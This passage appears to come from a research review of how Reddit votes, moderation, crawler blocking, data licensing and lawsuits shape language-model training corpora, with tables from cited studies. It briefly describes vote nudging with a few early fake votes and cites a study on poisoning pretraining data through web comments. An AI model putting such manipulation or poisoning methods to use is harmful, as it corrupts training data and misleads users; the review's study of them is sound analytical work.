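Glenski and Weninger ran a similar experiment on Reddit itself, where votes do affect visibility. For five months, their software gave random upvotes or downvotes to new posts and comments, left a third group alone, and checked the scores four days later. The results differed from the earlier ones:

| What received the random vote | Average effect of an upvote | Average effect of a downvote |
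|---|---|---|
| Comments on the unnamed site | +25% | no clear effect |
| Posts on Reddit | +11% | −5% |
| Comments on Reddit | no clear effect | −37% |

The difference in page layout may explain much of this. An upvote on a Reddit post moves it up the ranking, where more people see it. In a large Reddit thread, a single downvote can push a comment out of the 200 that most readers see, so fewer people can correct the vote. On the unnamed site, a downvoted comment stayed where it was. The Reddit averages need caution because a few posts with very high scores affect them heavily. Tests based on the order of scores did detect a small difference for upvoted comments.

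Herding by itself makes scores noisier but not politically biased, because a random vote favours no particular opinion. Real early votes aren't random, though, and if the people who browse a subreddit's newest posts lean one way, herding could magnify their preferences. The first experiment found herding in politics, but neither experiment tested whether it magnifies early voters' preferences.

### What 16,000 popular comments had in common

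Goyal, Lambert and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values*, looked for the qualities of comments that scored in the top 5% of their subreddit. They sampled 16,000 such comments, 100 from each of 80 popular subreddits in both 2016 and 2022, leaving out any that moderators or commenters had removed.

The researchers gave each comment to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, along with the comment it replied to and a description of the subreddit. They told the model that the comment had received many upvotes and asked for one to three keywords that might explain why. The model could answer "N/A" if the comment seemed to deserve downvotes. Software grouped similar keywords, and the researchers corrected the groups by hand. This produced 64 values for 2016 and 72 for 2022, with "N/A" included in both counts.

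| How widespread the value was | 2016 | 2022 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 60 of the 80 subreddits | 3 | 2 | humour, relatability |
| Between 20 and 60 | 13 | 20 | helpfulness, nostalgia, critical perspective |
| At most 20 | 47 | 49 | liberty, traditionalism, progressivism |

The third near-universal value in 2016 was conciseness. GPT-4o labelled 42% of all the comments humorous and 48% relatable, meaning readers could recognize their own experience in them. Humour appeared in every subreddit in both years, except in r/legaladvice in 2022.

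The openly political values were all local to particular subreddits. If these labels are right, a corpus of popular comments from a wide range of subreddits would contain plenty of jokes and personal stories, but its political values would depend more on which subreddits it included.

Some of the differences between subreddits match their rules. GPT-4o did not find the value "personal" in r/science, where moderators remove personal anecdotes, or "guidance" in r/depression, which forbids clinical advice. Voters can only reward what moderators leave up, so the effects of moderation and voting are hard to separate in these subreddits.

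Two people checked the labels on 160 of the comments and judged 77% of the labels accurate. An open model, Gemma 3, produced very similar lists. A more serious problem is that GPT-4o saw only popular comments and knew they were popular. If 42% of ordinary comments are also humorous, voters don't favour humour. The prompt also encouraged the model to reuse its earlier keywords, which may have made common labels more common. The lists describe popular comments, and Goyal and colleagues do not claim that the lists explain the votes.

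GPT-4o answered "N/A" for 135 comments, most often because they contained offensive language or personal attacks. The researchers suspect that OpenAI's safety training made the model less likely to say anything good about such comments. These communities had rewarded some comments that an AI assistant would have voted down.

### Kindness is a poor guide to popularity

Goyal and colleagues also compared popular comments with less popular ones. From each subreddit, they took up to 2,500 comments in the top 5% by score and an equal number from the bottom 70%. They used existing classifiers to rate each comment for supportiveness, agreement and politeness, then combined the ratings into one measure of prosocial, or roughly kind and cooperative, behaviour.

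Among subreddits where this measure had a statistically significant relationship with popularity, the relationship was negative in 76% in 2016 and 82% in 2022. The clearest exceptions in 2016 included r/aww, a subreddit for pictures of cute animals, and r/science. On much of Reddit, then, supportive and polite comments were less likely than others to reach the top 5%.

The paper's best-known figure is that measures of prosocial behaviour failed to capture 82% of the values, averaged over the two years. The paper counted a value as captured if at least a quarter of the comments showing it had a high prosocial score, meaning more than one standard deviation above the mean. But only about 16% of all comments would score that high if the scores followed a bell curve, and many values would fail the test because they have nothing to do with kindness. More surprisingly, only 46% of the comments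 that GPT-4o had labelled "prosocial" scored that high. Either the classifiers miss many forms of kindness or GPT-4o used the label loosely.

### What members say they value

Asking members directly what they value avoids the problems of visibility and timing. Weld, Zhang and Althoff (2022), in *What Makes Online Communities 'Better'?*, surveyed 2,769 people about 2,151 subreddits. Respondents ranked nine values, including content quality and members' say in moderators' decisions, by their importance to each community.

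In the survey, quality ranked first on average, and democracy and community size ranked last. Safety, which the survey defined as the absence of offensive or harassing behaviour, ranked in the middle on average, but it came first in 171 communities and last in 176. Members of the same subreddit also disagreed more about how safe it was than about anything else. Moderators considered safety more important than other members did, and democracy less important.

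"Quality" also appears in GPT-4o's lists, but only as a local value, meaning one found in 20 subreddits or fewer. This is weaker evidence of hypocrisy than it looks, because a member of a joke forum may well use "quality" to mean good jokes, which GPT-4o would have labelled humour.

The conflict is clearer in r/AskHistorians, where readers ask about history and moderators enforce strict standards of evidence. *Deliberate Exposure to Opposing Views and its Association with Behavior and Rewards* (Efstratiou, 2024) cites interviews in which moderators there said that visitors mostly upvoted attractive comments that fitted their biases, while more accurate ones received fewer votes. A popular thread attracts many people who would not call themselves members, and their votes count equally. Weld and colleagues surveyed only people who considered themselves members.

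### The language that earns approval

*The Language of Approval* (Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan, 2026), which shares three authors with the earlier study of popular comments, tried to isolate the effect of wording. It used 11 million posts made in 100 subreddits between May and September 2020. It compared posts in the top quarter of scores for their subreddit and month with posts from the bottom half, after adjusting for the author's record, the time of posting and the subreddit. The sample contained three lower-scoring posts for each high-scoring one, so a typical post in it had a 25% chance of being in the high group. The last column below is calculated from that 25% baseline.

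| Change of one standard deviation | Odds ratio | Chance of a high score, starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Towards a broad prompt for discussion, away from a narrow request for help | 1.43 | 32% |
| More readable text | 1.40 | 32% |
| More sentences that are questions | 0.71 | 19% |
| More toxic language | 0.95 | 24% |
| More hedging, such as "maybe" | 0.97 | 24% |

Clear writing and inviting discussion helped a post much more than politeness did. The one-percentage-point penalty for hedging is relevant to concerns about overconfident models, but a drop that small would hardly change a corpus. No topic had a significant effect across the 100 subreddits as a whole. Newcomers had 6% lower odds of a high score than established users, even after the adjustments.

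The researchers call these effects causal, assuming that no unmeasured factor affects both the wording and the votes. This is a strong assumption for Reddit, where many posts are a picture with a title. If people like funny pictures, and funny pictures tend to have short, simple titles, the estimated effect of readability will include some of the effect of the picture.

Toxicity may also affect votes differently in comments. In a separate set of comments from 15 subreddits, choosing the less toxic comment did slightly worse than chance at finding the popular ones. Efstratiou cites a stronger case from r/The_Donald, where the 1,000 most upvoted comments of 2017 contained substantially more extreme and hateful speech than less popular ones. An average across Reddit can therefore show a small penalty for toxicity even though some communities reward it.

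### Can a language model tell what a community will upvote?

*VASTU*, a benchmark by Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026), contains 75,000 comments from 2016 and 2017, taken from 15 subreddits that cover gaming, science, questions and answers, advice, and politics. It has equal numbers of comments from the top 5% and the bottom 70% of each subreddit by score. A model has to predict which group each comment came from.

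The main measure is AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen popular comment above a randomly chosen unpopular one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, given only the comment and a simple prompt | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o, given only the comment and a simple prompt | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o, also given the subreddit's description and the preceding comment | 0.62 |
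| Two small models trained on the task, given the same context | 0.70–0.71 |
| ModernBERT, a text classifier, trained separately for each subreddit | 0.74 |

With simple prompts, the general-purpose models rejected over 80% of the popular comments. Better prompts reduced this by nearly 30 percentage points. The researchers read 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes and found that it often labeled short, witty comments as low effort and marked others down for swearing. In gaming subreddits, it misclassified inside jokes as irrelevant. In subreddits like r/AskHistorians, it overrated comments that sounded authoritative but were wrong or missed important details.

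These results are also relevant to the list of 64 and 72 values. GPT-4o could readily suggest why a comment was popular when told that it was, but it was not much better than chance at recognizing popular comments on its own. So its explanations may sound plausible without identifying what voters responded to.

Even a perfect judge of a community's taste could not score 1 on this benchmark, because some comments become popular through good timing or a high position. The best result, 0.74, still shows that votes follow a pattern that software can learn from text. Training on one subreddit at a time worked slightly better than training on all 15 together, which fits the other evidence that tastes are partly local. The general-purpose models in the test date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

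### Agreement with the majority, and who votes

Voters on a political forum might reward good arguments or simply their own side. Efstratiou tested a version of this question by studying users who were willing to hear the other side. The study covered two left-wing subreddits, r/ChapoTrapHouse and r/SandersForPresident, and two right-wing ones, r/Conservative and r/The_Donald, from 2016 to 2019. Some of their regular users had also posted in r/changemyview, where people invite others to argue against their opinions. Efstratiou matched these users with similar ones who had not posted there, and compared the scores both groups received in their home subreddits.

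The users who had posted in r/changemyview received lower scores than the others, by between 2.5% in r/Conservative and 19% in r/SandersForPresident, where they averaged 8.4 points per comment, compared with 10.2. The difference in r/Conservative was not statistically significant in most of the tests. All the effects were small by the usual statistical standards, and Efstratiou suggests that the gap came mostly from the very highest scores.

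If so, the effect on a corpus would depend on where its builder set the cutoff. Removing only comments with very low scores would hardly affect these users, but keeping only the most popular comments could reduce their share. Voters may also have been reacting to the style of the users who visited r/changemyview, which was more complex and less hostile, rather than punishing open-mindedness. The study compared users' average scores, so it does not show how their comments scored when they disagreed with the majority.

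Only a minority of a site's users vote, so scores don't measure the preferences of the rest. Glenski and Weninger cite a rule of thumb that about 90% of users only read, 9% vote or edit, and 1% write new material. The exact figures vary from site to site, but on any such site the preferences of a small, active group determine what everyone else sees.

Votes also affect what people write next. *The Language of Approval* cites earlier findings that Reddit users who received many upvotes or an award later posted content that was better received than it would otherwise have been. Disapproval seems to have less effect, at least at first. Efstratiou found that downvotes in r/changemyview did not drive people out in the short term. An upvote brings both encouragement and extra attention, so their effects are hard to separate. *Good Question!* (2026), which reports an experiment with random upvotes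 on Stack Overflow, treats this as a central problem.

### Bought and automated votes

Herding lets people manipulate scores with only a few fake votes, because early votes can attract real ones. In Glenski and Weninger's experiment, one artificial upvote made a Reddit post 24.6% more likely to reach a score of at least 2,000. Buying ten votes in the first few minutes might have a larger effect, but the experiment tested only one vote at a time. Sinan Aral, a researcher on the 2013 experiment, warned that political operatives and marketers could exploit herding. Marketers now have another reason to do so, because a recommendation that looks like an ordinary user's opinion may later reach people through a chatbot that searches Reddit or learned from it.

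Glenski and Weninger distinguish two methods of manipulating votes. In vote brigading, a large group agrees to vote a post up or down together. Reddit tried to discourage this by promoting special links that let visitors from another subreddit read a thread but not vote in it, so that fans of one baseball team, for example, could not easily bury posts by fans of its rival. Vote nudging uses only a few early votes and relies on herding, in which later voters follow earlier ones.

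Large, coordinated groups are easier to detect than a few well-timed votes. Glenski and Weninger used software to cast about 129,000 random votes on Reddit. They checked regularly and found no sign that the site had blocked the accounts or ignored the votes. They thought this was because their votes, unlike those of most vote spammers, did not favour any subreddit, author or type of content. A marketer's votes would have to favour something, which should make them easier to catch, and Reddit's detection has had more than a decade to improve since. But a dump normally records only a post's final score, so a dataset builder can't tell which votes came from people who liked the post.

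## Which of these decisions reach the training file?

A moderator's decision changes a corpus only if it comes before someone copies the text, or if whoever holds the copy later updates it to match. A web crawler often reaches a thread weeks or months after the discussion ends, when moderators have already made most of their removals. A program that copies comments as they appear may save a comment before moderators remove it. The same removed comment can therefore be missing from one corpus and present in another.

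### Copying before or after a removal

A copy of a forum includes the text of a removed comment only if the comment was copied before its removal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forum removes 200 comments. AutoModerator removes 120 within seconds, volunteers remove 60 over the next day, and the other 20 are removed weeks later, after complaints. A copy that captures each comment one minute after it appears will include 80 of the removed comments. A copy made after a week will include 20, and one made after three months will include none.

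In this example, every copy reflects the bot's list of forbidden words, but only the later copies reflect the volunteers' judgment. Community norms affect every copy because they influence what people post in the first place.

A copy made soon after posting can preserve a lot of text that moderators later remove. Chandrasekharan and Gilbert recorded Reddit's live stream for ten months and saved the text of 4,605,947 such comments.

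The content of deleted comments may matter more than their number. If someone copies r/AskHistorians before its moderators delete the jokes, a model trained on that copy could learn that people reply to historians' answers with jokes.

Hardly anyone has voted on a comment one minute after it is posted, so its score is uninformative. By the time the score is informative, moderators have usually had a chance to act too. A builder who filters by score will therefore tend to get the moderators' decisions along with the voters', unless the copying program saved the text early and collected the score later.

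### What is missing from the Reddit dumps

Some comments in the Pushshift files were removed before Pushshift copied them, and others were removed afterward. *Behavior Change in Response to Subreddit Bans and External Events* (2021), which used 6.2 billion comments from these files, warns that anything deleted before collection is absent and that later changes may not show, because Pushshift collected posts soon after people wrote them. Yet many removals left a marker in place of the text, and *Bottom-up systems at scale* (2024) uses these markers to count removals in 50,690 subreddits between 2015 and 2020. Each record includes the times of posting and collection, so a dataset builder could calculate how long moderators had to act on a comment before Pushshift copied it.

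Several studies give figures for missing or unusable content, but none counts removals by moderators separately. *The anatomy of Reddit* (2018), a review of research on the site, reports a check for gaps in the consecutive numbers that Reddit assigns to posts and comments. *Time Is of the Essence* (2016) and *Nobody Wants to Work Anymore* (2022) report the number of comments before and after cleaning, and the percentages for these two studies are calculated from those totals.

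| Data | What was missing or dropped | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments, 2006 to early 2016 | Gaps in the numbering | 0.043% | *The anatomy of Reddit* |
| Reddit posts, 2006 to early 2016 | Gaps in the numbering | 0.65% | *The anatomy of Reddit* |
| Reddit comments | Author's name, because the account no longer exists | about 25% | *The anatomy of Reddit* |
| Reddit comments, 2007 to 2015 | Deleted comments, comments without an author, and bots | about 14% | *Time Is of the Essence* |
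| r/antiwork comments, 2019 to mid-2022 | Removed or deleted comments, and bots | 3.9% | *Nobody Wants to Work Anymore* |

The gaps in the numbering are tiny and may be quirks of Reddit's system, since a later collection had the same gaps. The dumps therefore hold a record of nearly every comment, though some of these records lack the comment's text.

The 25% and 14% figures are hard to reconcile, because a study that dropped every comment without an author should have lost at least a quarter of them. The figures may describe copies made at different times, since people keep deleting their accounts. Either way, most of this loss has little to do with moderation. When someone closes an account, Reddit removes the name from their comments but leaves the text, so a builder who drops those comments is removing comments by people who left the site. For the early years, it is also unclear whether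 the author or a moderator removed missing text.

The most useful of these figures is from r/antiwork, where at most 3.9% of comments were markers, and that 3.9% includes some bot comments. This is consistent with the overall removal rate of just under 2% that Ye and colleagues measured. The choice between an early and a late copy therefore affects a few comments in a hundred in an average subreddit, though it could affect about one in five in the strictest subreddit in their sample.

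Bans work differently, because they come long after most of the text was written. A crawler that visited Reddit after June 2020 could not collect r/The_Donald, but dumps made before the ban contain years of its posts. The ban affects a corpus made from those dumps only if the builder excludes the subreddit by name.

Copies of this kind have become harder to make. Reddit ended Pushshift's general access in 2023 and has since limited the service to moderators. *The Big Ban Theory* (2026), a dataset for studying moderation, leaves out removed posts because they are no longer accessible. It includes comments from subreddits affected by a wave of post removals in June 2022, covering the three months before and after. Someone using it can study how people reacted to the removals but not what the moderators removed.

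### How many comments survive in a web crawl

The crawl route is weak in a different way, because comments can get lost along with the rest of the page. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) measured this as part of a security study, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl for signs of a comment section. They then tested whether the software that extracts plain text from a page kept the comments, and whether the pages passed the filters used for Dolma 3, a later version of Soldaini and colleagues' open corpus.

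| Step | Rate | Pages left, out of 181,857 |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | about 6,180 |
| The comments survive text extraction | 71.9% | about 4,450 |
| The page passes the filters | 7.2% | about 320 |

Multiplying 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.072 gives about 0.18%, so roughly 18 in every 10,000 crawled pages end up in the corpus with readers' comments attached. The paper's figure is 0.13% because it uses the pass rate for pages with test comments that the researchers wrote. About 95% of the pages with comments drop out or lose their comments along the way.

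If pages with and without comments pass the filters at the same rate, about 2.4% of the documents in the finished corpus would include comments, which is the product of the first two rates. The share would be lower if pages with comments pass less often. The 0.18% figure is not the share of the finished corpus, because the filters discard most pages of every kind and leave a corpus much smaller than the crawl. Graf and colleagues point out that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, so even a small share of pages with comments can outnumber a source that people think of as central. These figures count documents, and comments may be a small part of each.

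The filters also assess whole pages, using criteria such as length, repetitiveness and language, so they can remove a thoughtful comment because the article above it is badly formatted and keep a nasty one under a good article. In the version with test comments, the rule-based filters passed 28.8% of pages, the English-language filter passed 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier passed 47.1% of the remainder. Graf and colleagues found that replacing the natural comments with test comments made no significant difference to whether a page passed.

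A website's own moderation matters more on the crawl route than it first appears, because it may be the only step at which a comment under a crawled article is judged on its own. In the Reddit portion of the original Dolma, by contrast, each comment was filtered separately for score and toxicity.

That moderator is usually a blogger. WordPress, the most common blogging software, accounted for 85.2% of the pages with comments, while phpBB and vBulletin, two popular forum programs, accounted for 0.4% and 0.3%. These percentages are only a rough guide, because they come from a separate count that found many more comment pages than a rate of 3.4% would produce. Common Crawl also misses comments that load only in a reader's browser, because it saves each page as the server sends it, before any scripts run.

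These rates come from one crawl, one set of filters and one method of detecting comments. Large AI companies run their own crawlers and may treat comments differently. But the measurements suggest that research on Reddit's moderation is a poor guide to the crawled part of a corpus, where much of the surviving discussion took place under blog posts.

### Sites that turn crawlers away

A crawler first needs access to a site. Most sites that want to restrict access do so through robots.txt, a public file that lists which crawlers may fetch which pages. Crawlers can ignore the file, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two recent studies in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed it.

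In August and September 2025, 10.6% of the million most visited websites fully blocked GPTBot, the crawler that gathers training text for OpenAI, and 9.5% blocked Common Crawl's crawler. Among the top thousand sites, about a quarter blocked GPTBot. News outlets blocked it more often than most sites, and the rate varied greatly with their politics and reliability, which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti measured using Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of 3,668 outlets.

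| Type of news outlet | Share blocking GPTBot |
|---|---|
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |
| High factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
| Low factual reporting | 3.7% |

A block keeps a crawler from collecting anything on the site, including the discussion under its articles, however well moderated. If neutral, left-leaning and right-leaning outlets each published a third of all news text, a crawler that obeyed these blocks would collect a mixture that was 19% neutral, 37% left-leaning and 44% right-leaning. None of the moderation biases in the earlier studies would shift a corpus that far unless moderators removed a much larger share of what people write.

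The difference between left and right is less certain than the difference between the centre and both sides. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also examined about 15,200 websites using a second measure, whether registered Democrats or registered Republicans shared their links on Twitter. Of the sites with a balanced audience, 18.5% blocked GPTBot, compared with 7.3% of sites with a strongly left-leaning audience and 7.0% of sites with a strongly right-leaning one. The gap between balanced and one-sided sites is also new. In September 2022, before ChatGPT, 2.6% of the balanced sites and 3.0% of the others blocked Common Crawl.

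#### Has blocking changed the training text?

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared a 2020 release of FineWeb, a large English corpus made by cleaning Common Crawl, with one from 2025.

| Share of FineWeb tokens | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| From hyperpartisan right-wing outlets | 19.3% | 24.8% |
| From hyperpartisan left-wing outlets | 18.9% | 22.4% |
| From sites with a strongly one-sided audience, left or right | 27.7% | 31.0% |
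| From outlets with high factual reporting | 0.46% | 0.26% |

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti call each of these a share of tokens without specifying which tokens. The first two are probably shares of the text from outlets with a political rating, because if they were shares of the whole corpus, nearly half of FineWeb in 2025 would be hyperpartisan news. The third row uses the Twitter measure, so its denominator is probably the text from sites with an audience score. The last row could be a share of the whole corpus, which would explain why it is so small. Until the denominators are known, the rows can't be added or compared with one another, so it is safer to read each as a trend.

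The reported trends are inconsistent about which side's hyperpartisan share grew more. In the table, the right-wing share grew faster than the left-wing share. In the same paper's discussion, text from hyperpartisan sites grew by 54.6% on the left and 43.5% on the right between the years before 2023 and the years after. Both sets of figures show that the hyperpartisan share rose.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti explicitly do not claim that blocking caused the rise, but a rough calculation suggests that it could account for much of it. If 27.7% of the text initially came from one-sided sites and the rest from balanced ones, blocking rates of about 7% for one-sided sites and 18.5% for balanced sites would raise the one-sided share to 30.4%, assuming every site publishes the same amount. That is close to the 31.0% in the 2025 release. But OpenAI only announced that sites could block GPTBot in August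 2023, so any change between 2020 and then had other causes. Common Crawl may have picked different sites, or partisan outlets may have published more.

The share of FineWeb text that a classifier rated as educational rose slightly, from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since, so here too there is less sign of damage than one might expect.

Blocking a crawler doesn't remove the copies it has already made. More than 20% of the pre-2024 text in FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb, came from sites that by August 2025 no longer let Common Crawl fetch those pages. A developer who trains on the older releases still gets that text, so blocking affects what models learn about recent years more than what they learn about earlier ones.

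Some publishers that block most AI crawlers make an exception for a company that pays them. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post*, *Le Monde* and several others allowed OpenAI's crawlers but blocked those of its competitors. Two developers that both obey robots.txt can therefore have different news in their training data.

### What Reddit sells

Reddit has taken the same approach on a larger scale. Before going public in 2024, it disclosed data licences worth at least $203 million over two to three years, according to 404 Media's *Reddit: 'We Are in the Early Stages of Monetizing Our User Base'* (2024). Google and OpenAI are the best-known licensees, and Google reportedly pays $60 million a year. *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search* (Fischer, 2026) puts Reddit's non-advertising revenue, which includes data licensing, at $48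 million in the third quarter of 2026. By then the site held more than 27 billion posts and comments.

Reddit's licensing contracts are confidential, as eWeek's *Reddit Sues Anthropic for Scraping Forums Without Permission* notes, so what licensees receive must be inferred from Reddit's public policy, its lawsuits and press reports.

| Kind of information | What public documents indicate |
|---|---|
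| Posts and comments | Included; OpenAI described its access as real-time when it announced its deal |
| Usernames and karma scores | Part of the "public content" that the policy covers |
| Private messages and moderators' mail | Excluded |
| Deletions by authors | Reddit notifies licensees, who must stop using the text |
| Removals by Reddit for breaking its site-wide policy | Licensees must respect them |
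| Removals by volunteer moderators | Unclear |

The information about scores and private messages comes from *Reddit releases new content policy locking public data* (2024), a news report on the policy. The policy counts scores as public content, but that does not prove that every licensee receives them as a separate field, let alone that anyone trains with them. Still, a developer with such a licence could filter posts by score without relying on an old dump.

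Reddit's "Compliance API" notifies licensees when a user has deleted something. Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Unveils Public Content Policy as License Deals Expand* (2024) reports that the policy bars licensees from using deleted posts and comments. Pixel Envy's *Reddit's Partner Policies, Applicable to 'A.I.' Licensees, Prohibits Using Deleted Posts* quotes the relevant passage, which covers content that users delete and content that Reddit itself removes for violating its Content Policy. The passage does not mention the much more varied removals that volunteer moderators make under their own subreddits' rules.

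This omission matters because a licensee that receives comments in real time, like the researchers who recorded the live stream, can store a comment before any volunteer moderator has seen it. Unless someone tells the licensee about later removals, the jokes from r/AskHistorians and the political threads from hobby forums may stay in its files. On the other hand, a removed comment is no longer public, so a licence for public content might implicitly exclude it. A developer could also wait and download threads after they have settled. Nothing that Reddit or its licensees have published rules out either possibility. The companies with the best access to Reddit may therefore train on less thoroughly moderated text than someone working from a web crawl.

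Even when a licensee is told quickly that a post was deleted, in practice it can only remove the text from its files, which changes the next model but not one already trained. Pixel Envy asks whether anyone can really disentangle a deleted post from a trained model.

### Lawsuits over copying without a licence

Reddit has sued several companies, accusing them of taking its posts without paying. In June 2025 it sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in a California state court. According to a summary of the complaint in National Law Review's *Beyond Copyright* (2025), Reddit alleges that Anthropic trained on posts scraped between December 2021 and October 2024, including deleted ones. It also alleges more than 100,000 unauthorized automated requests despite robots.txt and traffic limits.

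In its report on Reddit's complaint, National Law Review writes that Anthropic used the Compliance API without permission. The Decoder's *Reddit sues Anthropic for scraping site content to train Claude* says Reddit alleges that Anthropic never connected to it. The second version makes more sense, because Reddit also complains that a company without a licence cannot learn which posts users have deleted. If Reddit is right about this, an unlicensed copy would keep every post that its author or a moderator took down after it was scraped.

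Reddit based the case on its user agreement and on claims such as trespass and unfair competition, not on copyright. Anthropic argued that it was really a copyright dispute and moved it to federal court, but in March 2026 a federal judge disagreed and sent it back to state court. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, stresses that this order decides where the parties will argue the case, not who is right. The choice of law could still affect the outcome, because fair use, which has helped AI companies in lawsuits over books, is a defence against copyright claims but not against breach of contract.

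Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite an estimate by Longpre and colleagues that websites' terms of service restrict the collection of 45% of the text in C4, an older corpus made from Common Crawl, while robots.txt restricts only 5%. If courts enforce such terms against AI developers, much more text could become off limits than robots.txt alone restricts.

In a second case, Reddit sued the AI search company Perplexity in October 2025, along with SerpApi and other scraping firms. It accuses them of collecting Reddit posts from Google's search results, where Reddit's own barriers do not apply. Reddit (2025) alleges in its complaint that Perplexity's citations of Reddit increased forty-fold after Reddit told it to stop. Masnick (2026) objects that Reddit's users, not Reddit, own the copyright in their posts, and that SerpApi copied from Google without accessing Reddit. A judge had just dismissed a similar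 suit by Google against SerpApi, though Google may refile. Days later, the judge in Reddit's case largely refused to dismiss it, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*, and the case was still going in November 2026.

Search results add another delay between a moderator's decision and the training file. Google shows a page as it was when Google last visited it, so a post can stay in the results for a while after a moderator removes it from Reddit.

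### Reading Reddit without an account

On October 29, 2026, Reddit announced that it would become a mainly logged-in site. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the change was meant to improve users' experience, make advertising more effective and keep bots from scraping the site's content. Fischer reports that most of the unauthorized scraping Reddit detects is of pages anyone can read without an account.

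Reddit planned to begin testing limits on logged-out browsing outside the United States before the end of the year, but had not decided how much logged-out visitors would be able to read. The homepage will stay open, and people who follow a search result or shared link will still see that page. According to Oberoi (2026), in *Reddit is coming for logged-out browsing, and users aren't having it*, nearly 59% of Reddit's daily visitors in the third quarter were logged out. Logged-out visitors already could not see age-restricted content, so a crawler without an account would have missed it too.

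The new limits may change little for crawlers that obey robots.txt, because Reddit already uses that file to keep unlicensed crawlers away. They will mainly hinder scrapers that ignore the file. Licensing will continue, so Google and OpenAI should keep receiving new posts, while builders of open corpora should depend increasingly on old dumps. Many subreddits have adopted rules against AI-written posts since 2024. These rules would affect the licensees' training text but not the Reddit portion of a corpus like Dolma, whose dumps are older than the rules.

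## How did votes become a test of quality for the rest of the web?

Reddit's votes have helped determine which pages from the rest of the web are used to train language models. In 2019, OpenAI used them to choose web pages for a training corpus, and developers later trained software to find similar pages for other corpora. Recent filters are still trained on popular Reddit answers, but it is less clear that the votes themselves make much difference.

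### Three points on a link

OpenAI was collecting text to train GPT-2, the model before GPT-3. Common Crawl was the obvious source, but Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, found many of its documents unintelligible, and paying people to sort them would have cost too much. Instead, they downloaded pages linked from Reddit posts with a score of at least 3. They took this score as a sign that other users had found the link "interesting, educational, or just funny".

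This produced 45 million links. After removing duplicates, Wikipedia articles and anything posted after 2017, the researchers had about 8 million documents, which they called WebText. OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), describes them as pages that humans had "curated/filtered".

The curation was light, because a Reddit post starts with one point from its own author and needs only two more upvotes than downvotes to reach 3. The rule still excluded many posts, since most in Glenski and Weninger's sample finished below 3. For posts near the cutoff, one or two early voters decided whether a page was included. Those voters may not have read the page, since *Consumers and Curators* found that people cast most of their votes without opening the post first.

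Moderators also had some influence through rules such as r/politics's list of approved news outlets, though an article from another outlet could still qualify through a different subreddit. Radford and colleagues mention no list of excluded subreddits, so three points in r/The_Donald counted as much as three points in r/science. The rule applied to pages outside Reddit, so WebText included the linked articles but not the Reddit discussions about them.

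OpenAI kept WebText private, so other researchers rebuilt it as OpenWebText. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) found that 1% of the copy's 311,000 web domains supplied 75% of its documents. The BBC and the *Guardian* supplied the most, with 1.5% each. The rule allowed any page whose link a few Reddit users had upvoted, but it mostly selected mainstream news.

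OpenWebText2, a larger successor, kept the minimum score of 3 and added later months and other languages. Its documentation praises Reddit for providing "decentralized curation by design". The dataset also comes in a version with every downloaded page and its Reddit data, so other builders can choose their own cutoff.

### From a list of links to a classifier

WebText could include only pages that someone had posted on Reddit, so OpenAI needed another way to filter pages without votes. For GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) trained a quality classifier to distinguish WebText, Wikipedia and books from ordinary Common Crawl pages. Filtering reduced the Common Crawl text from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes.

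They also trained GPT-3 directly on an enlarged WebText, which held 19 billion of the 499 billion tokens available, or 3.8%. They sampled it so often that it made up 22% of the training text. On average, they used each WebText token 2.9 times and each Common Crawl token 0.44 times. A page that Reddit users had voted for therefore appeared in training more than six times as often, on average, as one that had only passed the classifier.

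The builders of *The Pile* (2021), an open corpus, relied on Reddit even more heavily in their classifier. They tried several kinds of text as good examples and settled on OpenWebText2 alone, so every good example had come through a Reddit vote. They copied GPT-3's method of choosing pages, which includes some chance:

keep the page if τ > 1 − score

The score runs from 0 to 1, and τ is a random number that is usually small. A setting called α controls how small, and the chance of keeping a page is (2 − score)^−α. *The Pile* used α = 3. The filter therefore kept every page that looked exactly like the good examples (scoring 1), 30% of pages that scored 0.5, and 12.5% of pages that scored 0. Overall, it kept 24% of pages. The randomness let in some writing that looked nothing like what Reddit users link to.

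For *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021), Gao trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 40-gigabyte samples, each filtered with a different value of α. Gururangan and colleagues report that Gao found aggressive filtering made the models worse at the tasks they were later tested on.

### A classifier trained on r/explainlikeimfive

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, compared many filters by training models on the results with a fixed recipe. Their best filter, often called the DCLM classifier, works as follows:

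1. Collect 200,000 good examples. Half are instructions with responses from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection that chatbots mostly wrote. The other half come from r/explainlikeimfive, a subreddit where people ask for simple explanations. Each of these joins a question to its top-scoring answer. The answer needs a score of at least 5, the question must not have a negative score, and the thread must have at least three comments.
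2. Collect 200,000 random web pages as bad examples, after basic cleaning to remove spam and other junk.
3. Train fastText, a simple and very fast classifier, to tell the two sets apart using single words and pairs of neighbouring words.
4. Give every page in the web collection a score, which is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the page belongs with the good examples.
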